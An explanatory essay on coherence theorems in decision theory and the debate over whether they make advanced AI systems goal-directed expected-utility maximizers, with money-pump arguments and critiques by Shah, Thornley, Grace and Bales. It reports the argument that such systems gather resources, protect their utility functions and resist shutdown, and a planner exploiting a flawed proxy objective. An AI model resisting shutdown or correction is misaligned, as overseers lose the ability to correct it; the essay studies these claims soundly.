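# Whether building an explicit objective into an AI system settles the debate over coherence theorems

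## What are coherence theorems, and what is a built-in objective?

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory. They show that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In what is called the coherence argument, some writers on AI safety use these theorems to predict how capable agents will behave. They expect such an agent to stop giving up things it values for nothing in return, and they hold that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as an expected-utility maximizer. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), accepts that there is some pressure toward expected-utility maximization but denies that advanced AI systems must end up as maximizers.

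Some AI designs seem to avoid the debate over coherence theorems. Their engineers write a cost function into the machine, which then picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The function is there whether or not a theorem implies that the agent must have one. Whether the theorems still matter for these designs depends on what the theorems assume and on what the engineers actually build.

### The four axioms

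John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known coherence theorem in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options with a probability attached to each possible outcome. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that the agent finds $A$ at least as good as $B$. If $A \succsim B$ but not $B \succsim A$, the agent strictly prefers $A$, written $A \succ B$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written $A \sim B$. The expression $pA + (1-p)C$ stands for a lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

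Completeness is the requirement that the agent can compare any two lotteries:

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{or} \quad B \succsim A.$$

The completeness axiom says that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This requirement looks less obvious in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), where the agent must rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If "preference" means whatever the agent would pick when forced to choose, its preferences are automatically complete, but if it means a judgment that one option is better, the agent may have no such judgment. Much of the case against the coherence argument depends on whether a rational agent must satisfy this axiom.

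Transitivity rules out cycles:

$$\text{if } A \succsim B \text{ and } B \succsim C, \text{ then } A \succsim C.$$

Independence concerns mixtures. For any third lottery $C$ and any probability $p$ above zero,

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

Mixing the same thing into both options, in the same proportion, must leave the preference between them alone. This axiom has a famous counterexample in human behavior, which the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes in dollars are these:

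| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 because they do not want to risk leaving with nothing when they could have 2,400 dollars for certain. The same people choose L3 over L4, where they could leave with nothing either way. L1 and L2 have identical prizes in the last column, as do L3 and L4, and without that column the two choices are the same. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both answers maximize expected utility, yet many people who give them do not seem foolish. A machine built to be cautious about risk can also make choices that no such assignment fits.

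Continuity is the most technical of the four:

$$\text{if } A \succsim B \succsim C, \text{ there is a } p \text{ between 0 and 1 such that } pA + (1-p)C \sim B.$$

Given three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. This means that however bad an outcome is, some chance of it is small enough to accept. People would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death, even though they often object that they would take no such risk for ten dollars.

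### What the theorem concludes, in both directions

An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a real number, such that for all lotteries $A$ and $B$

$$A \succsim B \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \sum_x A(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x B(x)\,u(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ in lottery $A$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit: $au + b$, with $a$ positive, does the same work as $u$. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the axioms in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and proved there both that such a function exists and that it is unique in this sense.

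The hard direction of the theorem is from the axioms to the utility function, and its proof shows how to measure $u$. Suppose a traveler ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. Continuity guarantees that the traveler finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Independence then lets us replace Bangkok with that gamble in any larger lottery without changing how good the lottery is. Enough of these substitutions reduce every lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The traveler prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

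The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order, which is easy to forget when writing a cost function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$, so the walker should leave it.

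The other direction is much easier. Suppose an agent already has a function $u$ and always ranks lotteries by its expectation, $EU$. Any two real numbers stand in some order, so its preferences are complete. The order of the real numbers is transitive, so its preferences are too. The expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of expected utilities, so

$$EU(pA + (1-p)C) - EU(pB + (1-p)C) = p\,[EU(A) - EU(B)].$$

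The common part $C$ has dropped out, so independence holds. Continuity holds because we can solve for the probability, which gives $p = \dfrac{EU(B) - EU(C)}{EU(A) - EU(C)}$ when $A$ is strictly better than $C$, and any $p$ works when they are equally good.

An engineer with a cost function needs only this easy direction. Minimizing expected cost $c$ is the same as maximizing expected utility $u = -c$, so a machine that minimizes the expectation of one fixed cost function in all its choices satisfies all four axioms. Nobody has to argue that competition or training would have pushed it to satisfy them. But the conclusion may not hold if the machine doesn't actually minimize that expectation, if the function changes, or if the function governs only some of the machine's choices.

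The two directions also leave different questions unanswered. The hard direction yields only a description that fits the agent's preferences. Several philosophers have pointed out that an agent that someone *can* describe as having a utility function need not *have* one, since other descriptions may fit the same preferences equally well. If the code contains a cost function, that doubt mostly goes away because anybody can read the function, but the machine's choices may still not fit it.

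Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is also limited because it takes probabilities as given, as in a casino. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from a different and richer set of axioms and derives the agent's probabilities along with its utilities. A robot in a corridor isn't given the odds, so its designers have to supply a component that predicts outcomes.

### The money pump

The theorem does not explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual answer is that an agent that violates them can be led into a certain loss. Davidson and colleagues published an early argument of this kind in 1955. The simplest case is a violation of transitivity.

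Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the one it prefers. It starts with $A$. A trader offers $C$ in exchange for $A$ and a penny, and the agent accepts because it prefers $C$. The agent then accepts $B$ for $C$ and a penny, and finally $A$ for $B$ and a penny. It now holds $A$ again and is three pennies poorer. The agent preferred what it got in each trade to what it gave up, but accepting all three was a dominated strategy, meaning that it was worse than an alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Refusing every offer would have left the agent with the same $A$ and more money. A series of trades like this is called a money pump.

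An obvious reply is that the agent could look ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that this works against the standard pump. An agent that foresees the third trade will refuse the second, because it can see that accepting $B$ leads to paying for $A$, and it prefers to stay with $C$. But there is a version that catches agents with foresight. The trader makes the offers in a different order and asks for payment at the beginning:

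1. The agent, holding $A$, may pay a penny to keep $A$ and end the matter. Otherwise it goes on to step 2.
2. It may swap $A$ for $B$ and stop. Otherwise it goes on to step 3.
3. It may swap $A$ for $C$, or keep $A$ for free.

Suppose the agent reasons backward from step 3, where it would take $C$, which it prefers to $A$. Step 2 is then a choice between $B$ and $C$, and it would take $B$. That makes step 1 a choice between $B$ and $A$ less a penny, and it prefers $A$ even at that price. It therefore pays a penny for $A$, which it could have kept by refusing three times. Looking ahead does not prevent the loss, because the agent's preferences cause it.

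Gustafsson requires that in any money-pump argument the agent know the whole set-up in advance and the trader not rely on information the agent lacks, since losing money to someone who knows more is no sign of irrational preferences. This condition matters a good deal for machines. Under it, Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Critics of the coherence argument contest the pump for completeness most.

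A machine that compares A, B and C by one unchanging function $u$ cannot have the cyclic preferences that the trader needs, because no three numbers satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$. This is the easy direction of the theorem in its smallest case, and it is the main reason a built-in objective can seem to settle the debate.

### The parts of a planning agent

A robot that carries parcels around a hospital might have a camera, a battery and a list of addresses. At each moment, it must decide where to go next.

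Its world model is a learned component that takes the current situation and a proposed action and predicts the situation that would result. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe this as a chain of state, action and next state. For example, given a camera image and the command "turn left", the robot's model might predict that the robot will be facing the elevators. A good world model has to represent several possible futures, because elevators are sometimes full and doors are sometimes shut.

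The built-in objective is the cost or reward function that the designers explicitly build into how the system chooses. The robot's might add up minutes of delay, battery charge used and a large penalty for bumping into people. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes a design for intelligent machines in which such a function is central. He calls it the intrinsic cost, a single number computed by a module that training cannot alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded rules of behavior as examples of what it might include. Working systems tend to use simpler costs. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a system that chooses between plans using only the squared distance between the predicted final state and a goal state, both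 in the model's internal coding of images.

A machine with a built-in objective in the full sense computes the cost while it is choosing. A reward that engineers use only during training is different. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that a system trained to earn a reward often does not adopt that reward as the goal it pursues afterward.

The planner is the procedure that searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. A common one, the cross-entropy method, draws many random sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation. In tests reported in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), the method used the world model to simulate 9,000 plans for each decision, each only 25 basic actions long. Most such robots therefore use receding-horizon planning: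 they plan a fixed number of steps, carry out the first action or the first few, observe again, and make a new plan.

Twenty-five steps may take the robot only as far as the lobby, when the parcel is for a ward on the fourth floor. A learned component called a critic, or value function, estimates the cost still to come after a given state. If it estimates that the trip from the lobby will take about six more minutes, the planner can add that to the cost of the steps it has worked out. In LeCun's design, the critic learns from stored memories of past states and the costs that followed them.

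Finally, designers can leave out the search. An amortized policy is a network trained to output an action directly, so the robot sees the corridor and turns left without comparing plans at that moment. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) contrasts Dreamer, which learns such a policy and a critic from trajectories imagined by its world model, with TD-MPC, which searches over a short horizon and adds a value estimate for what comes after. Dreamer's policy is called the "actor", which can be confusing because the "actor" in LeCun's proposal can also search for the action sequence that minimizes the cost function. According to Sommer and Schilling, the practical difference is that a planner checks each decision against the world model before acting on it.

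### Three kinds of fault

A robot with all these parts can still deliver parcels badly. Standard decision theory covers whether an agent's attitudes fit together, but not whether its desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable. A machine can fail at any one of these three while doing well at the other two.

A planner can have the wrong objective. A robot told to minimize its straight-line distance to the ward may drive up to the nearest wall and stay there. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a similar failure in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway. The planner minimized distance in the world model's internal coding, which correlated only loosely with real distance (0.426). Past about 120 units, the internal distance fell as the real distance grew, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal. The world model's predictions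 were good. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was only 0.189 times the error from assuming that nothing moved. When Singh replaced the objective without retraining anything, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. A planner that moves away from the goal because doing so scores better has violated no axiom. It has minimized the quantity its designers gave it, and that quantity counts as its objective even if they meant it as a stand-in for something else.

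A machine can also have the right objective and a mistaken estimate. Levine's example is a pizza-delivery drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address. Given that map, each of the drone's choices was the best available, and the choices are consistent with one another. A milder case is a robot whose critic underestimates the wait for the elevator by the same two minutes everywhere. Someone who knew the actual wait could profit at the robot's expense, but by Gustafsson's condition that would prove nothing about the robot's preferences, and the robot would need better data to fix the error.

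The remaining fault is residual incoherence: the system has a built-in objective but still makes choices that are inconsistent or dominated when judged by that objective. Suppose the hospital robot rolls from the lobby to the east corridor because the corridor looks better, then rolls back because the lobby looks better. It has learned nothing on the way, and nothing in the building has changed. By its own cost function it should have stood still, since it is back where it began with less charge in the battery. This is a money pump in which the robot loses battery charge instead of pennies. An observer can find the fault by comparing the robot's choices with its own objective and predictions, without knowing what the hospital wanted or whether the robot's map is accurate. The comparison has to hold the robot's information fixed, because turning back would have been sensible if a porter had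 blocked the corridor with a bed.

These faults can look identical from the outside. A robot going in circles may have a cost function that rewards distance covered, in which case circling is what it should do by that standard. Its world model may predict on every lap that the locked door will be open this time. The robot is incoherent only if its objective and its predictions both favor going straight to the ward and it circles anyway.

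## Why do critics say the theorems do not make AI systems expected-utility maximizers?

Nobody in this debate denies that a machine that always minimizes the expected value of one fixed cost function satisfies the four axioms. The coherence argument concerns the harder case of an advanced AI system that nobody gave a utility function. Defenders of the argument expect such a system to become an expected-utility maximizer because otherwise it would keep wasting things it values. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument.

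### The argument step by step

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to make the argument, in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). Omohundro held that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics and show drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) made the link to the theorem by stating that a system can represent its preferences by a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. According to the paper's abstract on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

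The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who has 100 million dollars and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert spends a million dollars on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a dialysis machine that would save three people for 100,000 dollars. He could have saved more lives with less money. If Robert could not save more lives by spending his budget differently, then his choices fit some fixed price per life (apart from complications when a large purchase doesn't fit the remaining budget). For instance, he might pay for everything that saves a life for less than 500,000 dollars and refuse anything more expensive. Robert doesn't need to have such a number in mind. Yudkowsky claims more generally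 that when an agent is not throwing away things it wants, we can view it as having consistent values.

As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. Certain theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.
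4. Agents of that kind pursue goals in the world. They gather resources, protect their utility functions and resist shutdown.
5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will do these things.

Steps 1 to 3 follow the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reconstruction in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Steps 4 and 5 add the conclusion that writers on AI risk usually draw.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

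In 2018 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, attacked the move from "maximizes expected utility" to "pursues goals". Shah asked what a utility function may be about. Suppose it can be about whole histories, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. Take any agent at all in a deterministic world, let $H^*$ be the history that its behavior brings about, and define

$$U(H) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H = H^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

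The agent gets the highest possible utility by doing exactly what it does. Shah's own version works action by action and also covers worlds with chance in them. If the agent's policy is $\pi$, so that it takes action $\pi(h)$ after history $h$, then let $U(h,a)$ be 1 when $a = \pi(h)$ and 0 otherwise. The agent collects one unit at every step, and any other policy collects less. (One repair is necessary where the agent's actions can end the run early. The agent might then give up a unit now in order to survive and collect more later, so a single deviation has to cost it all later units too.)

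The construction also works for a robot that only twitches. This robot maximizes expected utility perfectly, but it doesn't gather resources or resist being unplugged. If every possible behavior maximizes the expectation of some utility function, then knowing that a system is a maximizer doesn't help us predict what it will do, and the argument can't get past step 3.

The same reinterpretation can make the apparent victim of a money pump coherent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent whose preferences look circular but may be consistent. The agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Such preferences are less contrived than they sound. *Coherence arguments imply a force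 for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) points out that people pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, and nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped them, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

Shah objected only that the theorems can't show by themselves that advanced AI will pursue goals. Shah still thought people were likely to build systems that do, and did not conclude that advanced AI is safe. Shah also expected an agent that maximizes an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, since a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

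Several replies try to make the theorems rule out some behavior. The most direct is to allow only utility functions over states of the world, not over histories. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small result of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their deterministic world, only the final state has value, and some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states are equally good. For example, suppose the hospital robot can end its shift in the pharmacy or the laundry, and can reach either from both the lobby and the east corridor. It goes to the pharmacy from the lobby but to the laundry from the east corridor. The first choice is optimal only if $u(\text{pharmacy}) \ge u(\text{laundry})$, and the second only if $u(\text{laundry}) \ge u(\text{pharmacy})$. Both can be optimal only in the trivial case where the two utilities are equal.

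The claim that a system maximizes utility over final states can be false, so it is informative. But utility over final states leaves out much that people and machines might reasonably care about. Someone who wants to keep a promise, or to see Paris and come home, cares about a sequence of events, which no function of the final state captures. Utility over whole histories can represent such preferences, but it fits any behavior, and the theorems don't determine how much of a history the utility function should cover.

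If we observe only a single run, the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility is trivial, because some utility function always ranks that run's history highest. An engineer can learn far more by running the same code in a thousand situations, and Shah has granted that the claim is no longer empty once we know what the agent would have done in other circumstances. We would still need a rule for which outcomes count as the same, because a utility function over histories can treat each of the thousand runs as a new case.

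Training may supply that rule. If developers score a system on later outcomes, a policy that wastes energy going in circles will score poorly, and training will tend to remove it, even if the policy maximizes some odd utility function over histories. This seems a good reason to expect capable systems to care about outcomes, but it is a claim about how people train AI systems and can be made without the theorems.

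Another reply asks whether we should model a system as a maximizer, rather than whether we can. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a system pursues goals if treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. A program that predicts the twitching robot need only print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world and then looks for the action that best fits a utility function rigged to favor twitching would be much longer and no more accurate. But treating a chess program as a maximizer is efficient, because working out what would win the game is quicker than working through the code by hand.

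This test matches how people talk about goals. But Shah pointed out that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something, and that doesn't make the laptop dangerous. The test is also hard to use in advance. To find out whether the maximizer model predicts a new system's behavior well, we have to know what the system does, and by then we could answer the question about danger directly.

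### What each theorem establishes

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that certain theorems connect expected utility with dominated strategies. Thornley checked the results that AI safety writers had cited for this claim and found that none establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries that satisfy the four axioms fit a utility function | Nothing about dominated strategies |
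| Savage | A richer set of axioms yields both probabilities and utilities | Nothing about dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of the same type, with its own axioms | Nothing about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together lose for certain | Limits beliefs, not preferences |
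| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Nothing about preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences at the outset |

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, because it is about dominated strategies. But it applies only to an agent that can already rank every option, and the argument still has to show, among other things, that advanced systems will do so. Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook preferences that merely contain no cycles for a full ranking. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticizes Omohundro on other grounds,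 makes a similar mistake when it describes the theorem as a proof that other agents or the environment can exploit anything that is not a maximizer.

Many of the comments under Thornley's post were about the title. Commenters objected that the theorems exist and are plainly about coherence in some sense. Yudkowsky had used "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behavior will look consistent in some corresponding way. Thornley replied that however one specifies the behavior and the consistency, either the premise is false or the conclusion about AI systems doesn't follow from it. Thornley seems to be right on the substance. Calling the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a coherence theorem is harmless as long as nobody cites it as evidence that non-maximizers lose money.

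The claim in step 1 also has a counterexample that doesn't involve completeness at all. In *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, a player may refuse to bet, in which case nothing happens, or may bet by naming an integer. If the integer matches a hidden one the player loses, and otherwise the player wins. Winning is better than nothing, and nothing is better than losing. No other strategy dominates refusing, because whichever integer the player names might be the hidden one. To see that refusing also maximizes no expected utility, let winning be worth $W$, losing $-L$ and refusing 0, and let $p_n$ be the probability that the hidden integer is $n$. Refusing is at least as good as naming $n$ only if

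$$(1-p_n)W - p_n L \le 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p_n \ge \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

This would have to hold for every integer, but infinitely many probabilities can't all exceed the same positive number and still add up to 1. The example needs infinitely many integers. With only a thousand, each equally likely, refusing would be optimal for a player who thinks losing is at least 999 times as bad as winning is good. The game therefore refutes step 1 as a general statement, but not for a machine with finitely many options.

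Money-pump arguments are supposed to supply the link between axioms and losses that the theorems lack. Thornley calls them arguments rather than theorems because each relies on assumptions about how the agent chooses, and those assumptions may be false of a machine. Bales examines Gustafsson's near-pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but would take $B$ for sure over any gamble between $A$ and $C$, however small the chance of $C$. Let $A^-$ be $A$ with a penny missing, which the agent still prefers to $B$. Then it prefers $A^-$ to every one of those gambles, so it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of $C$, however small. The agent has no guaranteed loss, since it gets rid of a risk in return for the penny, though the payment may seem extravagant. Bales thinks an advanced system could well behave like this, for instance if it treated some outcome as infinitely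 bad.

### The money pump for completeness

The argument depends mostly on completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected-utility maximizer, and Gustafsson assumes complete preferences in his money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity.

An agent with no preference between two options is either indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. Thornley distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot will make them choose it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If so, they have a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

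The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Let $A$ be the egg with a dollar, $A^-$ the egg alone, and $B$ the album. The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ and has a gap between $B$ and each of the other two. It starts with $A$ and knows both offers in advance.

1. It may keep $A$ or swap it for $B$.
2. If it swapped, it may keep $B$ or swap it for $A^-$.

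The agent does not prefer $A$ to $B$, so it might make the first swap. It does not prefer $B$ to $A^-$, so it might make the second. If it makes both swaps, it has pursued a dominated strategy, because it ends up with only the egg when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

Thornley objects that the agent's preferences here permit the loss but don't require it, unlike in the pump for cyclic preferences. The agent could refuse either swap without going against any preference. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping $A$ for $B$, the agent has turned down $A$, so it refuses to swap $B$ for $A^-$, which is worse than $A$.

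The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, at least if the agent knows what is coming and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down $A$ and now faces $B$ and $C$, and the rule forbids $B$ because $B$ is worse than $A$. The agent would then have to take $C$ although it prefers $B$ to $C$. But if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, then $A$ is also better than $C$. Both remaining options are therefore worse than $A$, and an agent that looks ahead would never have turned down $A$ to reach them. This is an advantage over cyclic preferences, where an agent can avoid the money pump only by refusing something it prefers.

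Another simple rule works less well. Wentworth had suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This blocks the pump above. But suppose the trader first offers $B$ for $A$ and then offers $A^+$, a slightly better $A$, for $B$. The agent refuses the first trade, so it has no $B$ to trade for $A^+$ and is left with $A$.

Sami Petersen formally stated a rule like Thornley's in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) and proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow it without pursuing dominated strategies. Petersen also examined how far such a rule restricts the agent's later choices and so leads it to act as if its preferences were complete.

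Gustafsson defends the opposite view. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on what it passed up earlier. Having once held $A$ therefore can't make it irrational to take $A^-$ at the second step, because the agent does not prefer the alternative, $B$. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, since they leave the agent worse off than if it had done nothing. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational. A rational agent must therefore keep $A$ whenever the alternative leads to a choice between $A^-$ and $B$. Gustafsson uses this requirement to construct a further pump in which the agent has no permissible way to avoid the loss.

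Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. Supporting that prediction would require showing that advanced systems will ignore options they have passed up. That is doubtful, because a few lines of code can keep a list of those options, and an agent that consults the list avoids losses. But a system that keeps no record of the options it has passed up can't follow the rule, and there is no guarantee that training will produce one that does.

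### Does such an agent end up looking complete?

Yudkowsky answered Thornley's post by offering to finish the proof. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money-pump cycle, and the agent would have no reason to object. Together with the complete class theorem, this was supposed to give a coherence theorem. But an agent with no preference between two goods can still prefer not to lose money, which gives it a reason to refuse some swaps. Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the agent ignores its earlier trades, an assumption Thornley rejects.

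A more searching comment is that, although the agent has gaps in its preferences, an observer may eventually be unable to tell it from an agent with complete preferences. Once the agent has turned something down, its rule makes it act consistently with that choice, so after many decisions it has settled most of the comparisons it is likely to meet.

This is correct for a single run. Suppose the gap between $A$ and $B$ survives a slight improvement on either side, to $A^+$ or $B^+$. Offered $A^+$ or $B$, the agent may take $B$. Offered $A$ or $B^+$ afterwards, it can no longer take $A$, because it has already turned down something better, so it takes $B^+$. An observer would say that it simply likes $B$ more. But now run a second copy of the same agent and start it with the other offer. Given $A$ or $B^+$, it may take $A$. No utility function over the goods fits the opening choices of both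 copies, because it would need

$$u(B) \ge u(A^+) > u(A) \ge u(B^+) > u(B).$$

Each copy acts as if its preferences were complete, but which preferences it appears to have depends on which offer came first. A utility function over whole histories could still describe both copies, but it could describe any behavior. How much the objection matters therefore depends on what we want to predict. Modeling an agent as a maximizer may work well for someone who has watched it for years, but completeness doesn't help someone predict what a newly built agent will prefer, because the agent's preferences leave the answer open.

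Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how AI systems behave, but he does not develop the case for this. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than Thornley. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory at all, and that the theory gives no guidance about which preferences are acceptable. Thornley suggests that designers might deliberately put gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown.

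### A force toward coherence, and what it costs

Even if the theorems proved everything their proponents claim, the premise that advanced systems will avoid dominated strategies would still need support, because proving that some agents lose money does not prove that they will change. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that the theorem does not directly imply that anything will drive an AI to become a maximizer, and that some humans have no wish to become more rational in this sense.

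Grace gives the best account of what might drive AI systems toward coherence. An incoherent agent has a reason to reform its own preferences, its makers have a reason to build a more coherent one, and coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones. These pressures don't rule out incoherence, but each makes coherent behavior more likely, and Grace thinks likelihood is what matters. Shah had shown that any behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility, but that doesn't make all behaviors equally likely when waste puts an agent at a disadvantage.

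Grace also argues that an agent can have reason to change even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. Suppose the program has internal mechanisms that favor a membership, a better membership and more money, and that the weights of these mechanisms change from one comparison to the next. Then the program is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even if an observer could say that it enjoys agreeing to things.

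This is a strong reply to Shah if we can identify an agent's preferences apart from its behavior. Grace admits that it is unclear when an inner mechanism counts as a preference, and critics have emphasized this problem because, in practice, people tend to infer preferences from behavior. A written cost function is an unusually clear example of something inside the system that an observer can check.

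Grace also expects reform to make agents pursue goals more forcefully. If an agent is erratic about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to discover that it really wanted a particular sequence of red and blue choices. The reformed agent resembles the old one but wastes less. Grace presents these as guesses, and the strength of the pressure to reform is unknown. Humans still give the inconsistent answers that Allais described, even after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

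Bales gives reasons to think the pressure toward coherence may be weak. Company boards face intense competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. If such cycles were ruinous, companies would presumably have stopped voting. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because a mind that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Neither observation is decisive, as Bales says, but both make it harder to assume that greater capability brings greater coherence.

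Immunity to money pumps also has limited benefits. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses nothing to a money pump unless a trader knows about those preferences and has the right goods to offer. A trader who wants to take advantage of an AI system can also use other methods, such as lying to it or knowing more about the stock market, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against those.

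Making an AI system coherent also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into teaching the system about the stock market. Maximizing expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable once the agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world, although it can use a coarser description or an approximation. Bales describes another drawback, which arises when one AI system trains its successor. Suppose the first system prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$. A consistent successor can't have all three preferences, so suppose it prefers $A$ to $C$ instead. The successor will then pay to get $A$ instead of $C$, even though the first system prefers $C$. An incoherent agent may therefore have a reason not to make its successor coherent.

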